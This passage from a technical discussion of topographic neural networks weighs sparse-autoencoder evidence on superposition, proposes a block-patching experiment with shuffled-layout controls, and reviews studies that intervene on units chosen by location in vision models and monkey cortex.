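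Whichever autoencoder it was, more than half of its features were active on a typical token, compared with about 0.25% in the autoencoder that Li and colleagues used to study lobes. The features in the appendix were also much less selective than the network's own units. Their average selectivity was at most 0.026, equivalent to responding equally to about 89 of the 100 classes. An autoencoder should separate mixed signals, and this one apparently did not, so a drop from 1,274 to 1,134 is weak evidence about superposition.

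The drop might also reflect lower accuracy. Across the nine networks, differences in accuracy account for 72% of the variance in the number of active features, and the strongest penalty lowered accuracy. Ranka and colleagues point out this problem and call the result suggestive.

### An experiment that would test the layout

Testing whether a cluster on the map is a causal unit requires choosing units by their position. The 16-by-24 grid contains 273 different 4-by-4 blocks. For each class, one could pick the block that is most active on half of the images, then patch it on the other half.

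The comparison set should contain 16 units, no two of them adjacent. Each should be matched to a unit in the block by how much its activation changes between the two images, which removes the advantage of choosing active units. If the block still changes the class score more than the scattered set does, the layout has grouped units that work together in a way that can't be seen from their activation levels alone. The score should keep its sign, so that pushing the network toward a class counts differently from pushing it away.

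One should then shuffle the units' positions and repeat the whole test, including the choice of the best block and its matched set. Shuffling doesn't change the network, so any advantage that remains comes from the procedure. The advantage of real blocks should disappear after shuffling, be absent in networks trained without the penalty, and grow with α.

A positive result would not settle whether the grid adds anything to a list of which units respond alike. Units in a block have similar weights, so their effects may add up only because they are near copies. Comparing the block with a second scattered set, matched for correlation as well as activation, would test this. The grid would probably add little, since the outputs don't depend on it, but the layout could still be a convenient way to find groups of units that respond alike.

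Ranka and colleagues could do all of this without any new model training. No one seems to have published the full experiment on a transformer, but several studies have intervened on units chosen by their location in other networks.

### Interventions chosen by location

The closest work is by Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*. They simulated experiments in which neuroscientists had stimulated or silenced small areas of the inferior temporal cortex in monkeys. Each simulated intervention changed the activity of model units according to their distance from a point on the sheet. Schrimpf and colleagues set the strength and spread of the interventions from measurements of neurons and didn't adjust them to match the monkeys' behavior.

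A vision model trained with a spatial loss reproduced the main finding of each of the five experiments, including the effect of silencing face neurons on the ability to tell male from female faces. A model with a random layout reproduced only one. This makes sense because units in a small area of a random layout have unrelated preferences, so changing them all at once has no consistent effect on how the model processes faces.

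The control model was trained only on classification, so it differed from the topographic model in its weights as well as its layout. Shuffling the unit positions in the topographic model would separate the effect of layout from that of the weights. The benchmarks also test whether a model matches monkeys, and don't compare a compact patch with scattered units of equal activity.

Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tested such a model in monkeys. They placed a simulated grid of electrodes on the model's sheet where the model's responses best matched those recorded from a monkey's implant. They used the model to choose which electrode to stimulate and which images to show. Across the sites tested in two monkeys, the predicted and actual shifts in the animals' choices had a correlation of 0.53, although the model overestimated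 the size of the shifts.

The layout is clearly useful here, because an electrode affects nearby tissue and predicting its effect requires knowing which neurons are neighbors. Someone who patches a transformer doesn't need this information, because they can choose any set of units, near or far.

Lu and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in their topographic vision network, either in regions where neighboring units had similar preferences or in regions where preferences varied. At the lowest of three smoothness settings, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 30.5% when they silenced units in the regions with similar preferences, and to 21.1% when they silenced units in the regions with varied preferences.

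Losing the uniform regions, which look most like clusters on a map, thus harmed the network least. A region full of similar units holds few distinct signals for its size, so removing it does less damage. Patching, which replaces a region's activity instead of removing it, could give the opposite impression, because pushing many similar units in the same direction adds up their effects. Any claim that a cluster is "causal" therefore depends on which method the researchers used.

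After suppressing Topo-Omni's face-selective units, AlKhamissi and colleagues also suppressed units selective for bodies, scenes or objects, and face identification remained almost intact. This is good evidence that the face units have a specific role. The researchers write that face recognition depends on a "topographically localized cluster", but they chose the units by their responses. Suppressing the scattered face units in the version of the model trained without the spatial loss would show whether proximity matters.
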